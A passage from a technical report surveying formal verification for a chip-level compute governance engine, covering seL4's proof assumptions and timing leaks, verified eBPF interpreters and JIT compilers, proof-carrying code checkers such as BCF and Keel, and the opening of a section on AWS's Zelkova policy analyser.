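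The seL4 project has fully verified the mechanism that separates processes. However, the kernel's own reads and writes also go through address translation, and the proof assumes that they behave in a standard way. The developers proved the conditions they thought necessary for this, but the seL4 Foundation acknowledges that no machine check confirms the list is complete. Anyone porting seL4 to an unusual memory layout, such as one shared with an accelerator, would need to re-examine that list.

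The proof assumes that only the processor and its memory management unit access memory, or that any other device with direct memory access behaves correctly. This is the hardest assumption to meet on an accelerator, where copy engines, network cards and the compute units move data without involving the guarantee processor. If one of them can reach the guarantee processor's memory, the owner can program it to overwrite the count or the kernel's capability records without a capability check.

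For ordinary devices, the seL4 Foundation's answer is to verify the driver. In *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Gus O'Hanley of Galois, a formal methods company, describes verifying an existing Ethernet driver together with a model of the device that his team reconstructed from its datasheet. Such a proof is useful only if the device behaves like the model. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney notes in the same collection that datasheets are often wrong, so his group derives device specifications from the circuit design of an open-source chip instead. Even an accurate specification of an accelerator would have to allow for the accelerator running any code its owner supplies.

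An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) can check each device's accesses against a table of permitted addresses. seL4 supports this hardware on some platforms, but the proofs don't cover it. A safer design would give the guarantee processor private memory with no wiring from the accelerator's other units, and pass data to the processor only through the interlock. Hardware engineers could then check the assumption in the circuit's RTL.

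**Proof tools.** The proofs assume that Isabelle/HOL checks them correctly and that its logic is consistent. The seL4 Foundation considers the other assumptions much more likely to cause problems. That seems right, because a suspicious government can recheck these proofs, as it can CompCert's, but has no comparable way to recheck a chip that has already left the factory.

### Why a timing leak affects only confidentiality

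Finally, the proofs assume that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The seL4 Foundation says this is false. The confidentiality proof covers all storage inside the kernel but not timing.

Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, shows how information can leak between two isolated programs, S and T, that take turns on a processor and share a cache. S fills the cache with its own data. When T runs, it pushes some of that data out. S then times its own reads, and a slow one reveals which part of memory T has used. If T signs usage reports and its memory accesses depend on the signing key, S can learn something about the key without reading T's memory.

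Functional correctness still holds when the model omits timing, because it concerns the values the kernel computes and stores, and a slow read returns the same value as a fast one. Confidentiality concerns everything S could observe. It requires that two runs differing only in the secret look the same to S. If the secret affects only timing, the runs look identical in a model with no clock. The theorem is valid for that model, but a program that can measure time may still tell the runs apart. Omitting a device that overwrites the kernel's memory is more serious, because the device changes the stored values and so undermines functional correctness as well.

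A functionally correct kernel can still leak a key through timing, and whoever obtains the key can sign false usage reports. Under the proposed remedy, time protection, the kernel divides the outer cache between programs, clears the state inside the processor core at each switch, and waits until a fixed time before it starts the next program. Researchers have implemented this for seL4 on Arm, x86 and RISC-V, with added hardware support on RISC-V. In September 2026 they were still working on the proof. Until it is finished, a designer could keep the signing key in separate hardware that shares no cache with other firmware.

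### Which versions have proofs in 2026

A proof applies to a particular configuration, meaning a processor architecture together with a set of kernel options. This table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*:

| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine-code check |
|---|---|---|---|
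| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 6 board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 8M Mini board | Yes | No | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes, complete since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Announced in 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 32-bit Arm, real-time version | Down to the executable specification | No | No |
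| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

For RISC-V, the sources disagree about whether there is a proof down to executable code. RISC-V International (2021) announced one, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, a page by the research group that created seL4, also lists one. The seL4 Foundation's list of configurations does not. Such a proof applies to a particular build, so the makers of a governance engine would have to run the check on their own kernel anyway.

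The proofs do not cover the IOMMU, the boot code, or the debugging and profiling interfaces in any configuration. They also all assume a single processor core. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, qualifies the description of seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel for this reason. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules proofs for a multi-core design, with a separate copy of the kernel on each core, for the third quarter of 2028. A single-core guarantee processor that had to inspect heavy traffic would be hard to build unless dedicated circuits did most of the inspection.

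The real-time version can limit how much processor time each process uses. In Heiser's example, a network driver may run for 2 microseconds in every 10. In a governance engine, such a limit would stop a flood of network messages from delaying the evaluator. On RISC-V, a designer currently has to choose between this version, which has no integrity or confidentiality proof, and the standard version, which has both proofs but lacks these time limits. The standard version can run domains on a fixed timetable instead, but this is a cruder substitute because it wastes the time reserved for idle domains.

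Accelerator makers would also have to adapt the kernel to their own chips. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists several of NVIDIA's Tegra processors, which are small embedded systems, but no data-centre accelerators. NVIDIA uses its own separation kernel in its chip firmware. Porting seL4 to a new Arm board has become easier because proof support now extends to all the Arm platforms seL4 runs on, but a custom guarantee processor would probably need new proof work by specialists. The original proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years.

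## Can an interpreter or just-in-time compiler for downloaded code be proven correct?

seL4 can stop other firmware from tampering with the evaluator, but the parties to an agreement may want to change the evaluator themselves. The ten-line version understands only a limit and an expiry date. If the parties later decide to count training and inference separately, they will need a new evaluator and a new proof.

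They could avoid this by delivering each policy as a small program and building an engine that can run any of them. The engine stays the same when the rules change, so one proof about it covers every later policy. The engine could be an interpreter, which reads and carries out the program's instructions one at a time, or a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates the program into machine code on the device and then runs that code.

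### eBPF, Linux's version of pushed rules

Linux has accepted programs in this way since December 2014, through a system called eBPF. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A developer usually writes a program in C and compiles it to bytecode, instructions for an imaginary computer with eleven 64-bit registers and a small stack. The kernel checks that the bytecode is safe to run. A JIT compiler then translates it to machine code, or an interpreter runs it if no JIT compiler is available. The kernel attaches the program to a hook, such as the arrival of a network packet, and runs it whenever execution reaches that point. Programs can keep data in "maps", tables they share with other software.

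A governance engine could use the same arrangement, with the interlock as the hook, the usage count in a map, and a program that returns allow or deny. Linux users wanted it for a similar reason, since installing a modified kernel across a large fleet of servers can take weeks or months, but an administrator can load an eBPF program while the machines are running.

The compiled program runs with the kernel's privileges, so a bug in the JIT compiler can give an attacker control of the whole machine. In *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation*, Nelson (2025) reviewed the history of five Linux JIT compilers from May 2014 to April 2020 and found that developers had fixed 82 bugs that produced wrong machine code.

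### What a correct translation means

Linux's JIT compilers translate one bytecode instruction at a time, without looking at its neighbours. This makes the output slower than it could be, but it lets engineers prove each kind of instruction separately. In plain words, the theorem that Nelson uses for one instruction is:

```
Suppose  a bytecode state s matches a machine state m,
         the next bytecode instruction takes s to s' with events t,
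         and the JIT compiler emits machine code p for it.
Then     running p from m reaches a machine state m' that matches s',
         with the same events t.
```

A state includes the register and memory contents and the current position in the program. Events are actions visible from outside, such as writing to a map or calling a kernel function. The theorem has the same form as the simulation arguments in CompCert, except that the target is machine code rather than assembly.

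The instruction that adds register R2 to register R1 using 32-bit arithmetic is defined to add their lower halves, store the result in the lower half of R1 and set the upper half to zero. The JIT compiler for 64-bit RISC-V used to translate it to the processor's own 32-bit addition, `addw`. But `addw` fills the upper half with copies of the result's top bit, so that a negative 32-bit number remains negative as a 64-bit number.

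Suppose a policy counts in units of 10^17 operations, which makes the limit of 10^26 equal to 1,000,000,000 units. The chip has used 900,000,000 units, and a developer requests 1,500,000,000 more:

| | Upper half of R1 | Lower half of R1 | Value as a signed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the bytecode | `00000000` | `8F0D1800` | 2,400,000,000 |
| Result of `addw` | `FFFFFFFF` | `8F0D1800` | −1,894,967,296 |

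If the policy next checks whether the total, as a signed number, is below the limit, the check fails in the bytecode but passes in the machine code. The chip would then allow a workload of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, even though the policy is correct. If the policy compared unsigned numbers instead, the machine code would treat the total as about 1.8 × 10^19 and deny the request. Denial is the correct result here, but the same bug would block legitimate work elsewhere. Clearing the upper half of the register after the addition fixes the bug, for example by shifting the register 32 places left and then 32 places right.

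As with the wrap-around bug, an SMT solver can find this mistake by searching for values of R1 and R2 that make the two results differ. Any pair whose 32-bit sum has a top bit of 1 produces a difference. After the repair, the solver establishes that no such pair exists, which proves the translation of this instruction correct.

Nelson defines "matches" in the theorem to require that a bytecode register equal its machine counterpart only if the program has initialised that register. Requiring equality for every register would be too strict. After a call to a kernel function, eBPF treats R1 as uninitialised, while on 32-bit RISC-V the two machine registers that represent R1 hold the function's return value. This difference is harmless because the kernel's check ensures that no program reads R1 before writing to it again.

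Shared memory needs different treatment, because other software can change a map between two reads. In Nelson's model, a read may return any value, and the machine code must perform the same reads and writes as the bytecode, in the same order. This model would cover a policy that reads the usage count while the interlock updates it.

### Jitk's path from rules to machine code

*Jitk* (Wang, Lazar and colleagues, 2014) verified a complete path from readable rules to machine code. Its system is the closest precedent for a governance engine that receives its rules as programs. It replaces part of Seccomp, the Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program may make. A developer writes a default action, such as killing the program, and a list of exceptions. One compiler turns these rules into classic BPF, an older and simpler bytecode than eBPF, and a JIT compiler turns the bytecode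 into code for x86, Arm or PowerPC processors.

The main theorem, proved in Coq, is that if the system accepts a set of rules, the code it generates enforces them. Wang and colleagues also proved that the code always terminates and never uses more than a fixed amount of stack. Termination is easy to prove because classic BPF programs can only jump forwards.

The team had first tried to translate bytecode directly to x86 instructions, but found it hard to prove that the jump distances were right. They switched to translating it to Cminor, one of CompCert's intermediate languages, which uses named labels instead of distances. CompCert then compiled the Cminor code, and its existing proof covered that step. This kept the new proof to 2,300 lines, for 520 lines of implementation and 420 of specification.

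Jitk also proves that when an application packs bytecode into bytes with Jitk's own encoder, the kernel's decoder always recovers the same program. However, this proof would still hold if the encoder and decoder misread the standard format in the same way. In a treaty, each government might want to prepare policies with its own software, so the parties would need a proof that the decoder follows a written definition of the format.

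Wang and colleagues collected past bugs in kernel interpreters and JIT compilers. One interpreter checked that a four-byte read at position `k` stayed inside a packet by testing whether `k + 4` exceeded the packet's length, but for a very large `k` the sum wrapped around to a small number and the test passed. This is the same kind of error as in the ten-line evaluator. A JIT compiler in Linux replaced division by a constant with a faster multiplication and shift, so dividing any number by 1 gave 0.

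Jitk's JIT compiler is an OCaml program that Coq generates from the verified source. It needs OCaml's runtime system and a conventional assembler, so Jitk runs it as an ordinary process outside the kernel. A guarantee processor with little memory might not have room for the runtime and assembler, and the theorem does not cover them.

### Serval and Jitterbug find bugs in Linux itself

Nelson and his colleagues wanted to verify the compilers that Linux already used. In 2019 they published Serval, a framework for building automatic verifiers. A developer describes an instruction set by writing an interpreter for it in Rosette, a programming language that can run programs on unknown values as well as known ones. Running the interpreter on unknown values produces formulas for an SMT solver. The user writes no proof by hand, but the code being verified must not contain unbounded loops.

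The team used Serval to compare bytecode instructions with the machine code that Linux's JIT compilers emitted for them. They found 15 bugs, nine in the RISC-V compiler and six in the 32-bit x86 compiler. Linux's extensive test suite had missed all of them, and Linux's developers accepted the fixes and new tests. This was a search for bugs rather than a proof of correctness. It covered arithmetic and logic instructions but not jumps or memory, and the team had translated the compilers' C code to Rosette by hand.

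In *Specification and verification in the field*, Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020) extended the method to whole compilers with a tool called Jitterbug. They proved a general theorem in Lean that if the start-up code, the code for each instruction and the closing code are all correct, the compiled program produces the same events and return value as the bytecode. The solver then checks those three conditions for each JIT compiler.

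The theorem states that the machine code reaches a matching state after some number of steps, but that number varies when the code contains branches. To help the solver, Jitterbug uses a heuristic that stops execution when it leaves the block of code for the current instruction. If the heuristic is wrong, the proof fails, so it cannot cause a faulty compiler to pass. Multiplication and division are also difficult for solvers, so Jitterbug treats them as unknown functions that obey four rules, which the team proved in Lean. That is enough to show that the compiler uses the processor's division instruction where the bytecode divides, without reasoning about division itself.

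With Jitterbug, the team found 16 more bugs in five of Linux's existing compilers. One was in how the 32-bit Arm compiler handled shifting a number right by zero places. This should leave the number unchanged, but Arm's encoding of the instruction uses zero to mean 32 places, so the machine code set the number to zero. If a policy did this to a usage count, a heavily used chip would appear unused.

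Nelson's team also wrote a JIT compiler for 32-bit RISC-V, which Linux lacked, and Linux's developers accepted it after several rounds of review. They also merged the bug fixes and 12 patches that made the existing compilers' output faster or shorter. When another developer proposed support for longer jumps on 64-bit RISC-V, the team verified the change within days. Each compiler needed only 163 to 336 lines of its own specification, on top of shared models of eBPF and the processors. The median time to verify one kind of instruction was between 23 and 109 seconds, depending on the compiler, but the slowest took over two hours. The team had tried to build a verified JIT compiler in Coq in 2015 and suspended the attempt after two years.

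The new RISC-V compiler also shows that a proof can miss bugs when the specification is incomplete. An early version passed Linux's tests and a proof, but it had two bugs that the specification did not yet exclude. It allowed one too few jumps from one eBPF program to another, and it did not align the stack as the processor's conventions require. The team found both bugs when they completed the specification, and fixed them with further patches.

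Nelson judges that the final specification would have caught 80 of the 82 historical bugs. The other two were in the table that records where the machine code for each instruction begins. Jitterbug's proofs hold only if that table is correct and the processor matches its model. In earlier work on Serval, the team found that the U54, a commercial RISC-V core, ignored the setting that controls access to its performance counters. Any program could read the counters and use them as a covert channel. A governance engine that relied on that setting would have this leak even if its software were proven correct.

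### A verified interpreter for microcontrollers

A chip designer would choose a much smaller processor for a governance engine than those that usually run Linux. CertrBPF, which Yuan, Besson and colleagues presented in 2022, is an eBPF interpreter for microcontrollers that run RIOT, a small operating system for connected devices. Microcontrollers rarely have hardware that keeps one program out of another's memory, so the interpreter checks every memory access and blocks any outside the areas that the program may use.

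The team wrote the interpreter in Coq, derived C code from it, and proved that the C code keeps the same isolation property. The proof uses CompCert's semantics of C, so CompCert can extend the result to assembly. In 2024 Yuan, Besson and Talpin added a verified JIT compiler. The combined engine runs part of each program as machine code and interprets the rest. It was faster than the earlier versions on real microcontrollers.

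This is probably the best starting point for a guarantee processor. It shows that a complete interpreter for a practical bytecode is small enough to verify down to C. It also doesn't rely on a large operating system for isolation.

### More ambitious engines

The JIT compilers in web browsers are far more complicated. They first interpret a program, then compile the parts that run often, based on assumptions about which types of data will appear. If an assumption turns out wrong, they must return to the interpreter in the middle of a function. A governance engine has little need for such features, but proofs about them indicate how complex a compiler the proof methods can handle.

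Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2023), in *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, built a prototype, FM-JIT, that switches between an interpreter and compiled code. A program written in Coq cannot place machine code in memory or jump to it, so the team put these actions in a few small C routines and described in Coq what each should do. They proved that if the routines match their descriptions, everything FM-JIT does is a permitted behaviour of the original program. FM-JIT generates the compiled code with CompCert's back end and reuses that back end's proof unchanged. People still have to check the C routines by eye.

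*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) proves that the finished executable of a small JavaScript engine never crashes, whatever JavaScript program it receives. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, and the proof has 485,000 lines of Lean. In Ebner's model, a crash includes executing an illegal instruction, accessing memory without permission, or running new machine code while the processor's instruction cache may still hold an older version. The engine asks Linux to clear that cache after writing code. Work on the proof revealed a case where the engine did not check whether the request had succeeded.

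A JIT compiler generates machine code only after a program arrives, so Ebner's proof about that code has two parts. The first shows that whatever a Lean model of the compiler generates from any well-formed bytecode program is safe to run. The second shows that the compiler inside the executable writes exactly the code that the model generates. Because the proof covers the executable's own machine code, nobody has to trust the C compiler that built the engine.

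SafeJIT's theorem covers safety, not functional correctness, so a policy engine that answered "allow" to every request could satisfy it. Jitterbug's theorem would exclude that engine if the policy required a denial, but it covers only the translation of bytecode, not the surrounding software. A governance engine would need guarantees of both safety and functional correctness.

SafeJIT's result is best treated as provisional, because AI agents wrote the engine, the proof and the paper under Ebner's direction, and the proof files are not yet public. The AI authorship should matter much less once the files are released, since anyone can then run Lean's checker and read the theorem and the models it depends on.

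The projects differ in what they prove and where the proof stops. All of them also trust their proof tools:

| Project | What the proof establishes | Lowest level covered | Other trusted parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jitk | Correct translation of rules, termination, limited stack use | Assembly | Assembler, OCaml runtime, 70 lines of input and output code, the rest of the kernel |
| Jitterbug | Correct translation of bytecode | Machine code | Conversion between C and the verified version, table of code positions, processor model, cache clearing |
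| CertrBPF | Memory isolation by the interpreter | C | The later steps of compilation |
| FM-JIT | Correct execution of the source program | Assembly | Assembler and the C routines |
| SafeJIT | No crashes | Machine code of the whole executable | Models of the processor and of Linux, and on x86-64 the script that extracts the code for the proof |

### Interpreter or JIT compiler?

An interpreter is easier to prove correct than a JIT compiler. Its code is fixed, and the main task is to show that each branch carries out its instruction as defined. For a JIT compiler, engineers have to reason about both the compiler and all the code it might generate. The six Linux JIT compilers that Nelson's team verified with Jitterbug have between 1,025 and 1,964 lines of C each. Jitterbug's model of eBPF, which is an interpreter, has 471 lines, although an interpreter written in C for a real device would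 be longer. In SafeJIT, the JIT compiler accounts for the largest part of the proof. Its RISC-V version has about 1,400 lines of C and needed 51,095 lines of Lean. A new processor design would also require a new JIT compiler, while an interpreter written in C could stay as it is.

JIT compilers are used for speed, and Ebner measured SafeJIT's compiled code at 2 to 25 times the speed of its interpreter. Code from a simple JIT compiler can still be slower than directly compiled code. In *Kops*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran 27 small programs through Linux's JIT compilers, and the results took 1.57 times as long as directly compiled code on x86-64 and 1.98 times as long on 64-bit Arm. An optimising compiler working from the same bytecode recovered more than 90% of the difference, but putting one in the kernel would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. Kops instead adds fast versions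 of single operations. For example, Linux's JIT compiler translates a bit rotation into 15 machine instructions, which Kops replaces with one. For each of seven such operations, a Lean proof shows that the fast version has the same effect as the bytecode it replaces.

Whether a governance engine needs this speed depends on how often it makes decisions. Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bytecode instructions, and an interpreter spends 20 clock cycles on each. On a processor running at one billion cycles per second, a decision takes 20 microseconds, which is negligible if the engine decides once per workload. If it had to check every 4-kilobyte packet on a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, it would have only about 80 nanoseconds for each. A JIT compiler that ran the policy 25 times faster would still need 800 nanoseconds, so checking every packet would require dedicated circuits. In this example,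 a JIT compiler would be worth the extra proof only for decision rates between these two, such as when a policy examines samples of the traffic.

The two designs also make different demands on memory. An interpreter treats a policy as data, so the chip's designers can put the interpreter in read-only memory and block the processor from executing anything else. A JIT compiler must write instructions to memory and later execute them. SafeJIT writes the code, gives up permission to change it, and only then makes it executable, so the same memory is never writable and executable at once. This prevents a running policy from rewriting itself, but the engine must still be able to turn new data into executable code. If an attacker can alter the data just before it becomes executable, for instance by disturbing the chip's voltage, the processor will run the attacker's instructions.

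A policy's author can also choose constants that form useful machine instructions when the JIT compiler copies them into its output. An attacker who finds another bug can then jump into the middle of those constants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Jitk's theorems do not prevent this technique, known as JIT spraying. Requiring signatures from several parties would make it harder to load such a policy, but the constants could look harmless to everyone who signs.

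One argument against an interpreter is that, as Nelson notes, major Linux distributions removed the eBPF interpreter from their kernels, partly because it was more exposed to attacks on speculative execution. These attacks exploit processors that run instructions ahead of time on a guess, leaving traces of secret data in the cache. A designer could avoid the problem by choosing a simple guarantee processor that does not speculate, in which case an interpreter is the better choice for decisions about whole workloads.

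An interpreter can also check each memory access as it happens, as CertrBPF does, so that a badly written policy cannot damage the engine's other data. Linux's JIT compilers leave most such checks out of the machine code to save time, so Jitterbug's theorem applies only to programs that are already safe. Linux relies on its load-time check to reject the others.

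## Can a device safely check a proof that arrives with the code?

Linux's load-time check has to find a reason why every memory access in a new program is safe, under strict limits on time and memory. The analysis it uses is large and rejects many safe programs, and bugs in it can let unsafe ones through. *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reports at least 73 bug fixes among changes that touched only this check between Linux 6.3 and 6.13. A guarantee processor would have even less room for such an analysis.

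Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The sender of a program could therefore search for the proof with large tools on a fast computer, and the device would need only a small program to check it.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996) developed this idea in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and called it proof-carrying code. The receiver publishes a definition of safe behaviour and rules for turning any program into a formula. If the formula is true, the program is guaranteed to be safe. The sender applies the rules to the program, proves the formula and attaches the proof. The receiver then applies the same rules to the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves the formula this produces.

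In their example, a kernel keeps a table with two words for each process, a tag and a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. It sends the kernel this code, shown here in simplified form:

```
read tag
read data
if tag == 0: stop
write data + 1
```

The kernel works backwards from the last line and combines what each line requires into a formula. The formula requires both words to be readable and, if the tag is not zero, the data word to be writable. This follows directly from the rules of the table. If an attacker deletes the third line, the formula requires the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. That doesn't follow from the rules, so the old proof no longer fits and no valid one exists. An attacker who alters the code or the proof can at best get the kernel to accept a different program that is also safe.

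Necula and Lee tried the method on four network packet filters of 8 to 47 instructions, hand-written in machine language. Their checker was about five pages of C and took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds per filter on a 175-megahertz processor. The filters then ran without added run-time checks, about ten times as fast as interpreted ones. Producing the proofs was the hard part, and Necula and Lee considered automating it one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

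### Requesting a proof only when the kernel's analysis fails

Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) proposed the same approach for eBPF in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), applications would have supplied complete safety proofs, but these were very large and the project ended.

Two newer systems keep Linux's own analysis and use proofs only where it fails. Sun (2025) proposed the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) in a set of patches titled *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the kernel can't show that a memory access is safe, it retraces the instructions that led there and builds an exact formula:

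```
the program takes this path   AND   the access is unsafe
```

The kernel pauses its analysis and passes the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which runs an SMT solver. If no values satisfy the formula, the solver returns a certificate that derives a contradiction from it step by step. The kernel checks each step before continuing its analysis, so nobody has to trust the solver's more than 500,000 lines of code. With BCF, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed.

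Proof-Carrying BPF, by two of Keel's three authors, produces the certificates in advance. The compiler runs a copy of the kernel's analysis to find where that analysis will fail, then stores the certificates in the program file. This would suit a governance engine better, because the whole update could arrive as one file, even one delivered by hand. BCF's exchange would probably involve the owner's computer, and an owner could hold up an unwelcome rule by never returning the proof.

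Neither system is an established part of Linux. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), who maintains eBPF, replied to Sun that many of the rejected programs failed in similar ways, and asked which gaps in the kernel's analysis the proofs would close. If there are only a few gaps, it may be simpler to improve the analysis.

### How a certificate recovers a lost bound

Cai and colleagues illustrate the method with a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number it wrote, `u`. The program stops if `u` is negative, which signals an error. The second call starts at byte `u` and may write up to `800 - u` bytes, so it cannot write past the end of the buffer.

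Linux's analysis stores a separate range for each value, so it doesn't record that a later start always means a shorter record. It records that the start and the length are each between 0 and 800. Adding the two ranges gives an end between 0 and 1,600, so the kernel rejects the program.

The formula to refute is that `u` is between 0 and 800 and the end is greater than 800. The certificate does this in 33 steps, numbered from 0, and takes up 852 bytes:

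| Steps | What they derive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 < 800 is false |
| 1–2 | `800 - u` equals `800 + (-u)`, and `u + (800 + (-u))` equals 800 |
| 3–22 | The second record starts at byte `u`, after removing conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers |
| 23–24 | The second record ends at byte 800 |
| 25–29 | "The end is greater than 800" is false |
| 30–31 | The formula to refute includes "the end is greater than 800" |
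| 32 | Contradiction |

The central step cancels `u`, which is also valid in wrap-around arithmetic. But 20 of the 33 steps deal with conversions that a human reader would skip, and such steps can make certificates surprisingly long. In one of Sun's examples, the program shifts a 32-bit number right until only copies of its sign bit remain, which gives 0 or −1, and then combines the result bit by bit with −134. The outcome is either 0 or −134, so it is never −136. The solver's proof of this has 715 steps and occupies 17 kilobytes.

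### Thirteen bugs in a small checker

BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, and Sun reported that tools for detecting memory errors had found none in it. When Cai and colleagues set out to describe it mathematically, they found 13 bugs. The checker accepted certain kinds of step without checking them, applied some false rules, omitted some necessary checks and contained several memory errors. One of the false rules holds for ordinary whole numbers but can fail when a product wraps around. The unchecked kinds of step were common in legitimate certificates, making up 7.2% of the steps in one set of real programs.

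A single false rule can defeat the whole scheme, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Cai and colleagues forged certificates and confirmed that a kernel with BCF's checker accepted them. The problem affects only kernels with Sun's patches, which the team had to add to Linux for its tests.

Their replacement, Keel, reads the same certificates. The team first wrote a checker in Lean and proved by induction that every conclusion it records follows from the formula under test. If the last conclusion is a contradiction, nothing can satisfy the formula. The team then wrote a version in a small subset of C and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does. Together, the proofs give three guarantees for every possible input:

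- **Soundness.** Keel accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution.
- **Memory safety.** The C code never performs an undefined operation, and it frees all the memory it allocates.
- **Limited cost.** Time and memory grow at most in proportion to the size of the input.

The third guarantee stops an attacker from blocking the device with a short certificate that takes too much time or memory to check. A file can define each term as the sum of two copies of the previous one, so that 40 definitions describe an expression with about a trillion parts. Keel sets a time budget and a memory budget when it starts, and subtracts from them before every operation whose time or memory use depends on the input. It rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. In the tests, no certificate failed for this reason.

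As with CompCert's theorem, a program that rejected everything would satisfy these guarantees, so tests still matter. Of 1,891 certificates from BCF's evaluation, Keel accepted the 1,522 that the old checker accepted and 16 more valid ones. It also processed 64 million randomly altered certificates without crashing, hanging or leaking memory. Inside the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall. Both took 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of certificates. For the rest, the median time was 55 microseconds with Keel and 110 with the old checker.

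At 6,600 lines of C, Keel is much larger than Necula and Lee's five-page checker, mainly because it supports 50 kinds of proof step. Sun points out that two kinds would be enough in theory, including one that breaks arithmetic down into operations on single bits. The rest keep proofs short. A governance engine's designers could choose a simpler checker and accept longer proofs, particularly if rules change only a few times a year.

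### What Keel's users still have to trust

Cai and colleagues list the parts that their proofs assume are correct: the kernel code that builds the formula, their definitions of fixed-size arithmetic and of the C subset, their descriptions of the kernel functions Keel calls, a 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Users also rely on Lean's proof checker. AI tools helped write the proofs and the code, as they did for SafeJIT, but Keel's files are already public.

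The first item is the weakest. If the kernel wrote 8,000 instead of 800 in the formula, it could accept a flawless proof for a program that overflows the buffer. Sun's first set of patches alone changes about 1,400 lines of the load-time check. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues have spent four years applying automatic proofs to the part of this check that tracks values. They found that some of its operations gave wrong results on their own, but a later step corrected them.

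A governance engine could avoid much of this risk because its policy language would not need eBPF's many ways of calling into Linux. Necula and Lee build their formulas with one short rule for each kind of instruction. For a comparably small language, engineers could probably prove such rules correct too.

### Certificates for rule updates

If an interpreter checks each memory access as it happens, as CertrBPF does, a certificate of memory safety adds little. It would let the device reject a faulty policy on arrival, instead of stopping it in the middle of a decision. Certificates would be more useful for properties of the decisions themselves. For a policy without loops, the device could build formulas much like BCF's:

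| Property | Formula that the certificate must refute | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No use after expiry | The policy returns ALLOW and the expiry date has passed | The date itself |
| Fixed ceiling | The policy returns ALLOW and the true total is 10^27 or more | The usage count |
| No loosening | The new policy returns ALLOW where the current one returns DENY | The current policy |

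The ceiling would catch the wrap-around bug in the ten-line evaluator, provided the formula computes the total with 97 bits, so that the sum of two 96-bit numbers can't wrap. Keel can do this, since it handles numbers of up to 255 bits. The faulty evaluator allows a request whose true total is nearly 8 × 10^28, so the formula has a solution and a sound checker will reject any certificate.

A certificate proves only the property that the device requests. If the device requested only the third property and the current policy had the wrap-around bug, the new policy could have it too. The third property, taken literally, would also block every licence renewal, because a renewed policy allows work on dates when the old one would not. The formula would have to exempt the expiry date, and a careless exemption could create a loophole.

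Policies with loops, such as those that add up the totals of many chips, need more than a single formula of this kind. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype whose certificates include an invariant for each loop. The checker confirms that each invariant holds and is strong enough to show that every memory access is safe, so it doesn't have to search for invariants itself. A central problem, according to Fink, is agreeing on the definition of safety that the sender and the checker share. That would be harder still for rival governments, which would also have to agree, before the chips ship, on the properties to be proved. If an ordinary update could change those properties, a signer could replace them with trivial ones.

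The device would still need signatures. A certificate doesn't show that anyone approved a policy, and the certificate for a withdrawn policy remains valid forever. Similarly, Alden (2025) reports that Linux 6.18 added signing for eBPF programs. The kernel already checks these programs for safety, but some users want to load only approved ones.

Checking a typical certificate should take little time and memory. If a guarantee processor were 100 times slower than the server in Keel's tests, the check would take about 1.3 milliseconds, which is negligible even with a new policy every ten minutes. Keel's median memory use of 13 kilobytes would fit on a small processor, but the 9.5 megabytes it needed for the largest certificate might not. Keel's theorem limits the number of steps but not the time in seconds, so designers could set a maximum certificate size and measure the slowest case on their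 own chip.

The parties could instead check a policy on their own computers and sign it only if it passes. This is simpler because the chip needs no proof checker, and it is enough if every party can veto an update. Checking on the device matters when others can outvote a party or steal enough signing keys, because the chip would still reject a policy that exceeds the fixed ceiling.

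## How does Zelkova decide what a set of access rules allows?

Parties that check a policy before they sign it can run a full SMT solver on an ordinary computer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organisations, runs solvers on its customers' access rules on a very large scale. Those rules determine who may use a customer's data and machines, and a mistake can expose a company's files to the whole internet. Mistakes are easy to miss because the effect of one line can depend on every other line.

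*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) presents AWS's tool, Zelkova. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and uses SMT solvers to answer questions about the policy, such as whether an arbitrary user could overwrite a certain file. A separate evaluator applies the policy to actual requests.

### From a policy to a formula

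An AWS policy is a list of statements. Each statement either allows or denies certain requests, and it identifies them by up to four features:

- the principal, meaning the user, account or service that makes the request
- the action, such as reading a file
- the resource, such as the file itself
- an optional condition, for example on the date or on the network that the request comes from

A policy allows a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. The order of the statements doesn't matter, and a request that matches none of them gets no access.

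Backes and colleagues use two policies for the files of a university course as an example. In this simplified version, `tas` are the teaching assistants, and `*` stands for any number of characters:

```
Policy X    allow  students  read  cs240/Exam.pdf
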